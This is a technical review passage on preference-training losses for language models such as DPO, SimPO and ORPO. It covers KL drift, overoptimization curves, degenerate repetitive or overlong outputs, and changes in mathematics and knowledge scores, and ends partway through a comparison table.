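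For this model, a smaller $\beta$ raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 even though it also increased divergence from the starting model. Meng and colleagues suggest that there may be little benefit in staying close to a weak starting model, and this one had a length-controlled win rate of only 8.4% before preference training. Llama-3-8B-Instruct started at 26.0%, and they found that a large $\beta$ of 10 could work better for it. This fits their explanation, but the two models were also trained on different kinds of preference data, so the strength of the starting model may not be the cause.

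### Dataset responses and the model's own samples

Meng and colleagues measured KL on chosen responses from a held-out part of the dataset. RLHF computes its KL penalty on responses that the trained model writes, and the two measurements can differ greatly.

Suppose training leaves a model unchanged except that one response in ten opens with a token to which the starting model gives a probability of one in a million. After that token come 500 tokens of junk, each twice as probable under the trained model as under the starting model. The KL divergence is about 36 when measured on the trained model's samples. It is about 0.1 when measured on the starting model's samples, because these almost never open this way and show only that normal openings have become 10% less probable. Comparing the two models' full next-token distributions at every position of a normal response would give a total of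 about 1.1, because this would count the strange opening token but none of the junk after it.

A model can therefore show a small divergence on chosen responses and still degenerate in a tenth of its answers. A small divergence is better evidence that good text has not become much less likely under the model, a change that KL on the model's own samples can miss. In the earlier example where both probabilities fell, measuring on chosen responses would capture the full drop of 50 in the chosen response's log-probability.

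Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, use this to reinterpret the falling probabilities of chosen responses. Developers often fine-tune the starting model on the chosen responses before they run DPO. Those responses then look roughly like samples from the reference model, which gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{y_w}\big[\rho_\theta(y_w)\big] \approx -\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta\big]$$

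The right-hand side is the forward KL divergence, which averages over the reference model's samples instead of the trained model's. A KL divergence can't be negative, so if the approximation holds, any movement away from the reference lowers the chosen responses' log-probability on average. The approximation is less accurate for Meng and colleagues' Mistral-7B model, because they fine-tuned it on a different dataset from the one the preference pairs came from.

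### Loosening DPO's constraint

In DPO, developers can loosen the constraint that keeps the trained model close to the reference model by lowering $\beta$. Liu, Liu and Cohan did this for two starting models, their fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Tulu-2-7B (a fine-tuned Llama-2-7B). The table gives the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 and the share of held-out pairs in which the trained model assigned a higher probability to the chosen response than to the rejected one.

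| $\beta$ | Mistral-7B: win rate | Mistral-7B: pairs in order | Tulu-2-7B: win rate | Tulu-2-7B: pairs in order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.57% | 43.5% | 8.50% | 43.9% |
| 0.1 | 14.03% | 49.5% | 9.38% | 46.2% |
| 0.05 | 13.29% | 51.3% | 9.96% | 48.3% |
| 0.02 | 16.06% | 54.4% | 10.46% | 53.6% |
| 0.01 | 16.25% | 60.5% | 7.86% | 60.5% |
| 0.005 | 12.36% | 70.4% | degenerate | 68.0% |

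Differences of less than a point are probably noise, since Mistral-7B did slightly worse at 0.05 than at 0.1, but the overall pattern is clearer. Both models did better with a weaker constraint than the $\beta$ of 0.1 used in Zephyr and Tulu 2, two well-known open recipes, and both got worse soon after $\beta$ fell below its best value. At 0.01, Mistral-7B scored highest but Tulu-2-7B scored lower than it had before DPO, so a $\beta$ that is safe for one model isn't necessarily safe for another.

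Accuracy at ranking held-out pairs did not reveal the degeneration. It kept improving as $\beta$ fell, and the degenerate Tulu model ranked 68.0% of pairs correctly. Like KL on chosen responses, this test uses text from the dataset, so it doesn't show what the model writes.

Liu, Liu and Cohan found that the end-of-sequence token, which a model produces to stop writing, was among the small part of the vocabulary whose probabilities changed drastically. Its log-probability, averaged over the responses in a validation set, fell more than that of any other token that appeared at least 100 times. It fell further at smaller values of $\beta$, and the outputs generally became longer. A loss based on probability alone, with no reference model, gave this token even more extreme probabilities.

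A constraint on whole responses is poorly suited to catching a large change at a single token. Suppose a model stops with probability 0.9 at the end of a complete answer. If training lowers the log-probability of stopping by 3, the model will stop there less than 5% of the time. In a 300-token response, the same fall in total log-probability could come from lowering each token's log-probability by 0.01, which would have no noticeable effect.

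### Quality against KL divergence

$\beta$ sets the strength of a constraint but doesn't measure how far a model has moved. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues plotted each model's answer quality against its KL divergence from the reference model. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using about 92,000 preference pairs. They compared DPO, IPO and SLiC at seven values of $\beta$ each. Their form of SLiC uses probability ratios, so all three losses had a reference model. For each trained model, they sampled summaries of 256 held-out posts and had GPT-4 Turbo compare them with the summaries in the dataset.

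Win rates rose as the KL divergence grew, then fell. With the loosest constraints, the 6.9-billion-parameter models did best after only a quarter of one pass through the data, then got worse as the divergence kept growing. At the same $\beta$, the smallest model drifted much further and began to decline almost immediately, whereas the largest one showed little or no decline under IPO. DPO and SLiC produced a similar rise and fall in win rates with Google's Gemma2-2B on a dialogue dataset.

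The curve resembles one from reinforcement learning. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, trained models against a learned reward model and judged them with a second reward model that stood in for human preferences. The formula that Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues take from this work is

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big]}$$

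where $R$ is the gain in quality and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the data. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $\log d = a/b - 1$. The gain is back to zero at $\log d = a/b$, where the KL divergence is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times its value at the peak. The formula fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in $d$ did about as well, though, so the evidence for a hump is much stronger than the evidence for this particular curve.

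Reinforcement learning can produce the hump because the model keeps writing new text, which the reward model may misjudge. DPO scores only a fixed dataset, so Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues attribute its hump to the many solutions that the loss allows, some of which put high probability on responses outside that dataset. They tested this in a small tree of choices where they could follow the probability of every path. They trained a small network on three demonstration paths and then on a single preference pair. Under all three losses, paths outside the data gained substantial probability. The DPO results were noisy, and one pair is extremely little data, but the experiment shows that ordinary training can move towards the kind of solution in the earlier three-response example.

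They also repeated the plots with forward KL, estimated on held-out chosen responses, and found the same hump. Win rates at first improved while the chosen responses became less probable, so a drop in their probability is not in itself a sign of damage. Neither the training loss nor the share of pairs that DPO's reward ranked correctly had much relation to a model's win rate.

A tight constraint also had a drawback, because DPO's reward then tracked the length of responses more closely. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues suggest that a model kept close to its starting point relies on simple features of the data. Adding a penalty for length changed the curve but didn't remove the decline.

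### SimPO and DPO under the same conditions

The over-optimization experiments didn't test any reference-free loss, so they can't show whether SimPO peaks earlier or declines faster than DPO. A limited search for work from 2025 and 2026 found no study that trained models with both kinds of loss under matched conditions and measured KL on the models' own samples, though several came close.

*AlphaDPO* (2024) compares SimPO with a method that brings back a reference model to vary the target margin from pair to pair. AlphaDPO's KL divergence was about the same as SimPO's or slightly lower, on both chosen and rejected responses, and its win rate was higher. Across four checkpoints, its win rate fell only modestly as the divergence grew. This suggests that a reference model can improve results with little effect on drift. But the comparison again uses responses from the dataset, and it comes from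 the paper that introduced AlphaDPO.

*KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) plots performance against KL for DPO at four values of $\beta$, alongside a method that adjusts the strength of the penalty and two that update the reference model during training. All of these methods use a reference model, so the comparison does not test training without one.

The closest test of what models write measures the opinions they express instead of KL. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with DPO, SimPO and proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm with an explicit KL penalty. They asked the models 50 questions on each topic, sampled five answers to each question, and had GPT-4o estimate the probability that an answer supported, opposed or stayed neutral on the topic. Two authors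 checked 100 of these classifications and agreed with 92% of them.

With UltraFeedback as the preference data, SimPO moved about 18% of this probability from one stance to another on immigration, compared with about 12% for DPO. On climate change, SimPO moved about 27% and DPO about 10%. On abortion, DPO moved more than SimPO, about 13% compared with 10%. PPO moved nearly 20% on climate change, roughly twice as much as DPO, despite its explicit penalty.

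A second dataset gave a different ranking. Bhatia and colleagues had another model write one response in favour of a position and one against it for each of 9,453 prompts. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to prefer the supportive response. On immigration, DPO raised the probability of support by 0.53 and SimPO by 0.15, while PPO did not change it. Training on this dataset aimed directly at changing the model's stance, whereas the stance changes on UltraFeedback were largely a side effect, because its chosen and rejected responses mostly take similar positions and differ more in style.

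Bhatia and colleagues attribute SimPO's limited drift to the target margin, because the push on a pair weakens once the gap exceeds $\gamma$. If that were the main cause, a larger $\gamma$ should have produced more drift, but they found little change across a wide range of values. They also write that a smaller $\beta$ keeps DPO closer to the reference, but DPO's derivation implies the opposite, and Meng and colleagues measured the opposite. The stance measurements don't depend on either explanation. They show that removing the reference model doesn't reliably increase drift, and that the preference data can matter more than the choice of loss.

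### When drift is the improvement

A model that ranks most pairs the wrong way has to move from its starting point to learn from them, and the reference model can stop it too early. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) calls this "premature satisfaction". In the earlier example, the chosen response averages −1.4 per token and the rejected one −0.9, so with 100 tokens in each, the chosen response starts 50 behind in total log-probability. With $\beta$ at 0.1, DPO's weight on the pair drops below 5% once the gap has narrowed to 20, when the rejected response is still almost 500 million times more probable. With $\beta$ at 0.01, the gap has to shift by about 300 before the weight drops that low, which is more than enough to reverse the order. This helps to explain why Liu, Liu and Cohan's models ranked more pairs correctly at lower values of $\beta$.

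Updating the reference model during training can let the trained model move further. According to Liu and colleagues' survey, a fixed reference keeps training stable but may limit how far the model adapts, and one method did better with a changing reference. But an updated reference limits only the distance from a more recent version of the model, so the distance from the starting model can keep growing.

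Liu, Liu and Cohan also tried stronger models as the reference. With Mistral-7B-Instruct as the reference, their fine-tuned Mistral-7B reached a win rate of 20.25%, close to the reference's own 20.55% and above the 16.25% it reached when the starting model was its own reference. The best $\beta$ rose from 0.01 to 1.0, and this stronger constraint helped because it pulled the model away from its weak starting point and towards the better reference. Mistral-7B-Instruct did not help Tulu-2-7B, which never got back to its pre-DPO score and degenerated when $\beta$ was 0.1 or lower. Llama-3-70B-Instruct worked better for Tulu-2-7B, raising its win rate to 11.17%. Liu, Liu and Cohan suspect that the reference has to resemble the model being trained, but they have no measure of resemblance that would predict which references work.

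*IRPO* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues more broadly against staying close to a poor starting model. Its method regularizes towards the source of the chosen responses. Because the method can't query that source directly, it trains a classifier to tell chosen responses from rejected ones and uses it to estimate the probability ratios that the loss needs. Without length normalization, which DPO also lacks, IRPO had a higher length-controlled win rate than DPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct (40.0% vs. 39.0%) and Mistral-7B-Instruct (28.1% vs. 25.4%). But it did worse (12.9% vs. 15.1%) on a Mistral-7B model fine-tuned on open data, by far the weakest of the three starting models. If closeness to a poor starting model were DPO's main handicap, IRPO should have gained the most on that model.

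Drift is therefore easiest to justify early in training, when the preference pairs can still correct the model's errors. It is harder to justify once further drift mainly affects responses that the pairs don't cover, or a few tokens such as the one that ends a response. In the Pythia experiments, a run could pass from one stage to the other within a quarter of the data. The KL divergence at which this happened depended on the model's size and the loss, so no fixed limit on drift would suit every run. Developers have to find the turning point by sampling answers from successive checkpoints and judging their quality.

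## Repetition, runaway length and other degenerate outputs

The clearest examples of degeneration come from experiments that removed the reference model from the loss and replaced it with little or nothing. In the worst of these, the model repeated a single word. In others, it wrote sensible text that ran too long.

### Lowering a probability without limit

Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with a cruder baseline called unlikelihood, which raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one:

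$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{unlikelihood}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \alpha \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

The constant $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the downward push. The paper uses this baseline on its simplest task, in which GPT-2-large continued film reviews in a positive tone, but omits it from the summarization and dialogue experiments because it produced "generally meaningless responses". Both printed samples are attempts to summarize Reddit posts. One is the word "girl" followed by dozens of repetitions of "when". The other starts with an old woman tripping, which relates to the post, but then also turns into a string of "when". The paper includes no dialogue samples and doesn't report how often the failure occurred.

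One proposed explanation for degenerate outputs is that the loss minimizes the rejected response's probability without constraint. A log-probability has no lower limit, so the loss can always fall further by making the rejected response less likely, and the push to do so never weakens. DPO reduces this push through its weight $d_\theta$, which shrinks as the gap between the preferred and rejected responses widens.

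The same samples are the evidence for their claim, mentioned earlier, that DPO degenerates without $d_\theta$. If $d_\theta$ is a constant, DPO's gradient has the same direction as the unlikelihood gradient with $\alpha = 1$. But the reference model enters DPO's gradient only through $d_\theta$, so fixing the weight removes the reference model too. We therefore can't tell from the failure whether training needed the changing weight or the reference model. The failure is weak evidence against SimPO, whose weight shrinks as DPO's does.

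### Summed log-probability and the failure to stop

Liu, Liu and Cohan separated the two. They trained their fine-tuned Mistral-7B with the loss derived earlier from the entropy bonus, whose reward is $\beta$ times a response's total log-probability. This loss has a shrinking weight but no reference model, length normalization, likelihood term or margin. They also tried a reward based on how well the response predicts the prompt, $\log \pi_\theta(x \mid y)$. By Bayes' rule, this amounts to DPO whose reference is a frozen copy of the starting model that scores the response without seeing the prompt. The table gives each method's result at its best $\beta$.

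| Training | Length-controlled win rate | Pairs in order | Mean length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 7.57% | 43.5% | 205.0 |
| DPO | 16.25% | 60.5% | 359.4 |
| Total log-probability, no reference | 12.84% | 69.7% | 744.5 |
| Reference that doesn't see the prompt | 13.63% | 60.2% | 389.3 |

The model trained without a reference wrote answers more than twice as long as the DPO model's and 3.6 times as long as the starting model's, though they were still coherent. Asked for a recipe for canjeero, a Somali flatbread, it called the dish versatile, gave ingredients, numbered steps and two lists of toppings, then called the dish versatile again and wished the reader happy cooking. Liu, Liu and Cohan call this output overly verbose, but the model still scored five points higher than the starting model on a measure that adjusts for length.

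The extra length comes from how the loss weights pairs. Suppose the chosen response has 300 tokens, the rejected one has 200, and both have an average log-probability of −1.0 per token. Their totals are −300 and −200, so the pair is in the wrong order by 100 and gets almost full weight. To correct the order, training must raise the chosen response's average above −0.67, lower the rejected one's below −1.5, or do some of each. If the shorter response had been chosen instead, the totals would already be in the right order by 100, and the pair would get almost no weight. The model therefore learns mainly from pairs in which the longer response was chosen.

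A reference model removes this bias at the start of training because it also gives long responses low totals, and DPO counts only the change from those totals. The reference model doesn't need to see the prompt to do this, which would explain why the prompt-blind reference kept the mean length close to DPO's. SimPO removes the bias by comparing averages instead of totals. In the example, both averages are −1.0, so the pair starts with the same weight whichever response was preferred.

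An answer's length depends on when the model produces the end-of-sequence token. The reference-free loss gave that token more extreme probabilities than DPO did. Liu, Liu and Cohan also compared the token's log-probability at the end of chosen and rejected responses, and found a larger difference under DPO. So training without a reference changed the model's stopping behaviour more, but the model distinguished less between good and bad places to stop.

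### SimPO without its length normalization

Meng and colleagues ran nearly the same experiment by removing length normalization from SimPO, so that the reward was the total log-probability and the loss still included a target margin. On their Mistral-7B model trained on open data, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 21.5% to 11.9%. Liu, Liu and Cohan's 12.84% came from a similar starting model and the same preference dataset. In both experiments, the reference-free loss scored a little over three points below DPO.

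Meng and colleagues report that the model trained without normalization produced long and repetitive text, but their supporting analysis measures length and they don't give a repetition rate. They calculated the Spearman correlation between a response's length and its average log-probability per token on held-out data. This statistic compares rankings and runs from −1 to 1. It was 0.82 without normalization, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for SimPO, which was close to the starting model's value. Training without normalization therefore strengthened the model's tendency to assign higher average log-probabilities per token to longer responses. DPO also strengthened this tendency, but by less. Meng and colleagues suggest that DPO had this effect because it sums its gradient over tokens, which gives long responses more influence on training.

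DPO has a higher value of this correlation than SimPO, yet its answers were shorter in three of the four settings that Meng and colleagues tested, so the correlation does not measure how much a model writes. The table shows mean answer lengths on AlpacaEval 2, probably in characters. Liu, Liu and Cohan's lengths are probably in tokens, since similar starting models average 205 in their results and 914 in the table.

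| Training | Mistral-7B, open data | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Llama-3-8B, open data | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 914 | 1,676 | 1,082 | 1,920 |
| DPO | 1,477 | 1,808 | 1,585 | 1,883 |
| ORPO | 1,475 | 2,022 | 1,628 | 1,888 |
| CPO | 1,827 | 3,245 | 2,495 | 2,166 |
| SimPO | 1,868 | 2,193 | 1,795 | 1,825 |
| SimPO without normalization | 2,345 | 2,067 | – | – |

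CPO, which also compares total log-probabilities without a reference model, produced the longest answers of the four complete methods in every setting but the first. Its likelihood term evidently doesn't keep length down. ORPO compares average log-probabilities, and its answers were about as long as DPO's in three settings and about 12% longer on Mistral-7B-Instruct.

Mistral-7B-Instruct is an exception to this account. Removing normalization from SimPO made the model's answers 26% longer on Arena-Hard but slightly shorter on AlpacaEval 2 (2,067 vs. 2,193), where the length-controlled win rate still fell from 32.1% to 19.1%. Extra length can't explain that fall, so the summed reward must have damaged the answers in some other way. Repetition is one possible cause, since an answer can be repetitive without being longer than average, but the published figures don't show whether the answers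 were repetitive.

The complete SimPO loss has some effect on length too. SimPO's answers were 26% longer than DPO's on the first Mistral model and 3% shorter on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Meng and colleagues argue that SimPO exploits length very little, because its length-controlled win rate is consistently higher than its raw one. That is true in three of their four settings, but on Mistral-7B-Instruct the raw win rate was higher (34.8% vs. 32.1%).

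### The target margin, and SimPO with everything in place

Removing the target margin did less harm. With $\gamma = 0$, the length-controlled win rate fell from 21.5% to 16.8% on the Mistral-7B model trained on open data, and from 32.1% to 30.9% on Mistral-7B-Instruct. The margin was already small for the second model, whose tuned settings, $\beta = 2.5$ and $\gamma = 0.3$, set a target gap of only 0.12 in average log-probability per token, compared with 0.8 for the first model.

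Too large a margin is more dangerous. Meng and colleagues write that raising $\gamma$ helps at first but can eventually make the model degenerate. Their evidence is the falling win rate and less likely chosen responses described earlier, along with a wider spread of rewards. They don't print any text from such a model, so it's unclear whether its answers were repetitive, rambling or just worse.

Meng and colleagues saw no collapse when they used length normalization and a tuned margin. They print one answer each from SimPO and DPO to a question about telling genuine interest from politeness. Both are coherent, and SimPO's is better organized, though the researchers picked the example. User votes are better evidence. Meng and colleagues submitted a SimPO-trained version of Google's Gemma-2-9B-it to Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from different models and vote for the better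 one. It ranked 25th, while the original model ranked 36th. A model that often repeated itself or failed to stop would be unlikely to rise in the ranking.

However, Gemma-2-9B-it was already a strong model before this training. The clearest failure of the complete SimPO loss is still Çağatan and Akgün's overoptimized Pythia-1B runs. The word-level repetition came from the unlikelihood baseline, and the doubled length came from a reward without normalization, so neither resulted from using SimPO as its developers recommend.

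### Why a downward push favours tokens that are already likely

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, offer an explanation for the repetition. They found that the chosen response, the rejected response and every variant they tracked became less likely during DPO, and they asked where the lost probability had gone.

Their answer, which they call the squeezing effect, comes from the softmax function, the last step in a language model's prediction. The model gives each token $i$ a score $z_i$, and softmax exponentiates the scores and rescales them into probabilities $p_i$ that add up to one. Suppose training lowers $\log p_k$ for a rejected token $k$ by one gradient step of size $\eta$, and suppose for simplicity that it can adjust the scores directly. The scores change as follows:

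$$z_k \leftarrow z_k - \eta\,(1 - p_k), \qquad z_i \leftarrow z_i + \eta\, p_i \quad \text{for every other token } i$$

Every other token's score rises in proportion to the probability it already has. After rescaling, the likeliest token gains and most of the rest lose. Here is the effect on four tokens with $\eta = 1$:

| Token | At the start | After pushing D down once | After pushing D down five times | After pushing B down once |
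|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.600 | 0.683 | 0.971 | 0.809 |
| B | 0.300 | 0.253 | 0.026 | 0.110 |
| C | 0.090 | 0.062 | 0.004 | 0.073 |
| D | 0.010 | 0.002 | 0.000 | 0.007 |

The first push on D lowers its probability by less than 0.01, but A gains 0.083, mostly from B and C, which were not rejected. After five pushes A has 97% of the probability, although D started with only 1%. Pushing down B, a likely token, lowers C's probability less. Ren and Sutherland also find that, in general, the effect is worse when the rejected token is already unlikely and when the model's probabilities are already concentrated on a few tokens. This would fit their observation that longer fine-tuning before DPO makes the probabilities of both responses fall more steeply.

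Ren and Sutherland suggest that models may repeat phrases after preference training because the same few tokens keep gaining probability. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis that develops the same analysis, adds that the probability tends to go to tokens that are already frequent. The strings of "when" from the unlikelihood baseline look like an extreme case, since nothing in that loss weakens this effect.

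The upward push on the chosen response can cancel the effect. The two responses share the same text up to the point where they first differ. If C is the chosen token there and D the rejected one, DPO raises C's score and lowers D's by the same amount, so the terms that favoured A cancel and the ratio of A to B doesn't change. After that point, each response has its own preceding text, so the pushes no longer match at each position and squeezing can begin. SimPO divides each push by the length of its response, so unless the lengths are equal, the cancellation is inexact even at the first difference. A real model's positions also share parameters, and Ren and Sutherland acknowledge that this makes the effect more complicated than in their proof, which covers a single prediction.

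None of this depends on removing the reference model. The analysis was worked out for DPO, where the reference model only scales each update. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) found the same pattern when it applied DPO to programming tasks. All the tracked responses became less likely, whereas ordinary fine-tuning kept the chosen response's likelihood stable. A model trained with DPO can also degenerate even with its reference model in place, as a small Qwen2 model did when Liu, Liu and Cohan set $\beta$ to 0.001.

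The source of the rejected responses may matter more. Squeezing is strongest when the rejected response is unlikely under the model being trained, as responses written by other models often are. The model's own samples are usually more probable. The thesis therefore extends the fine-tuning data to make the rejected responses more likely before DPO begins, and other responses then lost probability more slowly. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) instead weakens the downward push only once a rejected response has become very improbable. It argues that negative updates are useful and do harm mainly at such low probabilities.

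SimPO's weight might give it a small advantage here. If the chosen response averages −1.0 per token and the rejected one −3.0, then with $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$ SimPO gives the pair an initial weight of 0.05, while DPO gives it 0.5. SimPO therefore pushes less on a rejected response that is already far less likely than the chosen one. But if both responses average −3.0, SimPO's weight is 0.73, so it offers no protection when both are unlikely. This reasoning follows from the formulas, and an experiment would be needed to confirm it.

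### Measurements of diversity and repetition

A model's answers can lose variety long before any single answer starts repeating itself. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) tracked this loss across the training stages of two model lines, Think and Instruct. The Think models lost most of their diversity during supervised fine-tuning, so DPO had little left to remove. The Instruct models still gave varied answers after fine-tuning, and DPO narrowed them sharply. The paper attributes the difference more to each model's state before DPO than to the preference data. A reference copied from the starting model can't restore variety already lost, and in the Instruct models it didn't preserve the variety that remained.

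*Antislop* (2025) trained models to avoid lists of 1,000 to 8,000 overused patterns and found that DPO reduced lexical diversity to between 74% and 92% of its original level. The paper's own method, which makes more targeted changes to token probabilities, kept it between 95% and 102%. Llama-3.3-70B tended to repeat itself under preference training, which the researchers avoided by training only its output layer. Suppressing thousands of patterns is harsher than ordinary preference training, so DPO may have reduced diversity more here than it usually does.

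Preference training can also fix repetition when the preference pairs target it. *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production* (2025) trained a model with DPO on data containing passages repeated 2, 4, 8 or 16 times. In three kinds of problem case, the share of outputs with repetition fell from 13–30% to 0%, from 60% to 2% and from 45% to 0%, though each kind was tested on only 25 to 30 cases. Training with the higher repetition counts, or a mixture of counts, worked best.

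All these measurements come from DPO. A brief search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no repetition rates or diversity scores for SimPO or ORPO, so it isn't known whether these two methods narrow a model's answers more than DPO does.

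## Mathematics and factual knowledge: comparisons across training methods

Researchers have measured mathematics and knowledge after preference training more often than repetition. The largest set of scores comes from Meng and colleagues, who took four starting models (fine-tuned and Instruct versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B) and trained each separately with nine preference losses. They tested the 36 resulting models and the four starting models on six benchmarks.

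Four of the nine losses use a reference model: DPO, IPO, KTO and R-DPO. KTO scores good and bad responses separately instead of comparing them in pairs, and R-DPO is DPO with a length penalty. The five without a reference model are SimPO, CPO, ORPO, SLiC-HF and RRHF. RRHF compares average log-probabilities, as SimPO does, but it also has a likelihood term, and its comparison term is zero once the chosen response has the higher average.

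### Knowledge tests

MMLU scores changed by more than two points in only two of the 36 runs, both on the fine-tuned Mistral-7B, where RRHF lost 2.7 points and ORPO gained 3.1. SimPO scored lowest of the nine loss functions on both Llama models, but its scores were only 0.9 and 1.4 points below the starting scores. DPO lost 0.6 and 0.2 points on the same models.

Scores on other tests with a factual element improved. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model prefers true answers to popular misconceptions, the fine-tuned Llama-3-8B rose from 45.3% to 59.5% after SimPO and to 53.5% after DPO. On ARC, a set of school science questions, it rose from 60.2% to 65.2% after SimPO and to 64.4% after DPO. Meng and colleagues suspect that the preference data contained similar prompts and examples that reward truthfulness.

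All of these are multiple-choice tests, usually scored by checking which listed answer the model assigns the highest probability. A model can therefore score well on them but still get facts wrong when it writes at length.

A reference model doesn't protect every kind of knowledge either. *Camels in a Changing Climate* (2023), the report on the Tulu 2 models, found that DPO left most capabilities unchanged but significantly lowered scores on TydiQA, a multilingual question-answering benchmark. The preference data may have contained too little text in those languages to preserve the ability.

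### GSM8K and the likelihood term

Mathematics varied much more. These are the GSM8K scores, in percent:

| Loss | Reference model | Likelihood term | Mistral-7B, open data | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Llama-3-8B, open data | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | – | 28.1 | 40.5 | 46.3 | 68.7 |
| DPO | yes | no | 21.8 | 40.3 | 38.7 | 49.8 |
| IPO | yes | no | 27.1 | 39.4 | 22.7 | 58.2 |
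| KTO | yes | no | 38.5 | 38.8 | 39.0 | 57.0 |
| R-DPO | yes | no | 18.1 | 37.0 | 39.3 | 43.9 |
| SimPO | no | no | 22.2 | 35.3 | 31.5 | 50.7 |
| RRHF | no | yes | 4.8 | 37.8 | 44.3 | 66.1 |
| SLiC-HF | no | yes | 33.7 | 39.7 | 48.8 | 66.6 |
| CPO | no | yes | 33.1 | 38.7 | 46.9 | 67.4 |
| ORPO | no | yes | 42.2 | 36.9 | 50.0 | 64.6 |

Averaged over the four models, scores fell by 2.8 points with reference-free losses and by 7.8 with reference-based ones. But they fell by 11.0 with SimPO, the only reference-free loss without a likelihood term. SimPO scored within a point of DPO on two of the models, and five and seven points below it on the other two.

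On the Llama models, the four losses with a likelihood term never left the score more than 4.1 points below where it started, while the five without one all lowered it by at least 7 points. If the term made no difference, a split this complete would occur on a given model about once in 126 times. Meng and colleagues similarly think ORPO's scores held up largely because of its supervised fine-tuning loss.

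The Mistral models fit this pattern less well. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, models trained with a likelihood term in the loss scored 38.3% on average, and those trained without one scored 38.2%. On the fine-tuned Mistral-7B, RRHF and KTO are clear exceptions. RRHF has a likelihood term but fell from 28.1% to 4.8%, and KTO has none but rose to 38.5%.

RRHF's result looks like a failed run. The same model also lost 6 points on ARC, so the damage went beyond arithmetic. On the other three starting models, RRHF lost only 2 to 3 points on GSM8K. Its likelihood term may have had too little weight, but SLiC-HF used a weight from the same range and gained 5.6 points, so a likelihood term does not guarantee that a model avoids such losses.

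KTO may get some of the same protection in another way. It scores each response separately, so a fall in the chosen response's probability generally increases the training loss, unlike in DPO. That would explain KTO's gain on the fine-tuned Mistral-7B, but not its drops of 7 and 12 points on the Llama models.

None of the nine losses in the table combines a reference model with a likelihood term. Meng and colleagues cite earlier work that combined them and preserved performance on mathematics. The two are therefore compatible, and the table is not an argument against reference models.

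### Keeping mathematics or learning less

The likelihood term could also preserve mathematical ability by limiting how much the model learns from the preference pairs. Llama-3-8B-Instruct started with a length-controlled win rate of 26.0% on AlpacaEval 2. Training with the losses that include the term raised it only slightly, to 26.9% with SLiC-HF, 28.5% with ORPO and 28.9% with CPO, while DPO reached 40.3% and SimPO 44.7%. Across the nine losses, higher win rates generally came with lower GSM8K scores, with a Spearman correlation of −0.85 on this model and −0.73 on the fine-tuned Llama-3-8B.

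Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, showed that ORPO's likelihood term can greatly reduce a model's win rate. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and then trained it with ORPO, once with the term and once without. The length-controlled win rate was 13.4% with the term and 24.1% without it, compared with 23.4% for DPO. They didn't measure mathematics in these runs, so the comparison shows only the term's effect on win rate.

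The trade-off between mathematics and chat performance isn't universal. On the fine-tuned Mistral-7B, ORPO's win rate of 14.7% was almost the same as DPO's 15.1%, and its GSM8K score was about twice DPO's. This single result is the best evidence in the table that a likelihood term can preserve mathematical ability with almost no loss in chat performance.

Meng and colleagues searched for the best learning rate separately for each loss, so the rows can differ in learning rate as well as loss. They were mainly trying to improve chat, not mathematics. SimPO's two largest drops on GSM8K came at its two highest learning rates. Each combination of loss and model has one reported score, with no repeat runs. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 1.4 points, not counting variation between training runs. Gaps of two or three points in the table are therefore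 weak evidence of a real difference, but a gap of 15 points is too large to be explained by this sampling error.

Scoring may matter more, because GSM8K is the only one of the six tests in which the model writes out its answer and a program then has to find the final number in the text. A model that has learned a new style of answering may solve the problem and still be marked wrong. Meng and colleagues list mismatched chat templates (the formatting that marks where the user's and the model's turns begin) among the possible causes of the drop. Scoring errors could produce the same correlation with win rates, since a model that learns more from chat data probably changes its style more.

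### A near repeat with the opposite result

In *LSC-DPO*, Qu, Han and colleagues (2026) used a very similar setup. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on the same open data, trained it on UltraFeedback with most of the same losses, and ran the same six benchmarks. They then repeated the procedure with Qwen3-8B, a newer model. For each study, the table gives the change in GSM8K score from the starting model, in points.

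| Loss | Llama-3-8B, Meng and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, Qu and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, Qu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −7.7 | +5.8 | +2.3 |
| IPO | −23.7 | +5.2 | +2.0 |
| KTO | −7.4 | +4.2 | +2.8 |
| R-DPO | −7.1 | −9.6 | +2.1 |
| SimPO | −14.8 | +3.3 | +2.7 |
| CPO | +0.6 | −1.0 | +1.4 |
| SLiC-HF | +2.5 | −2.7 | −2.2 |
| ORPO | +3.7 | −4.9 | −14.7 |

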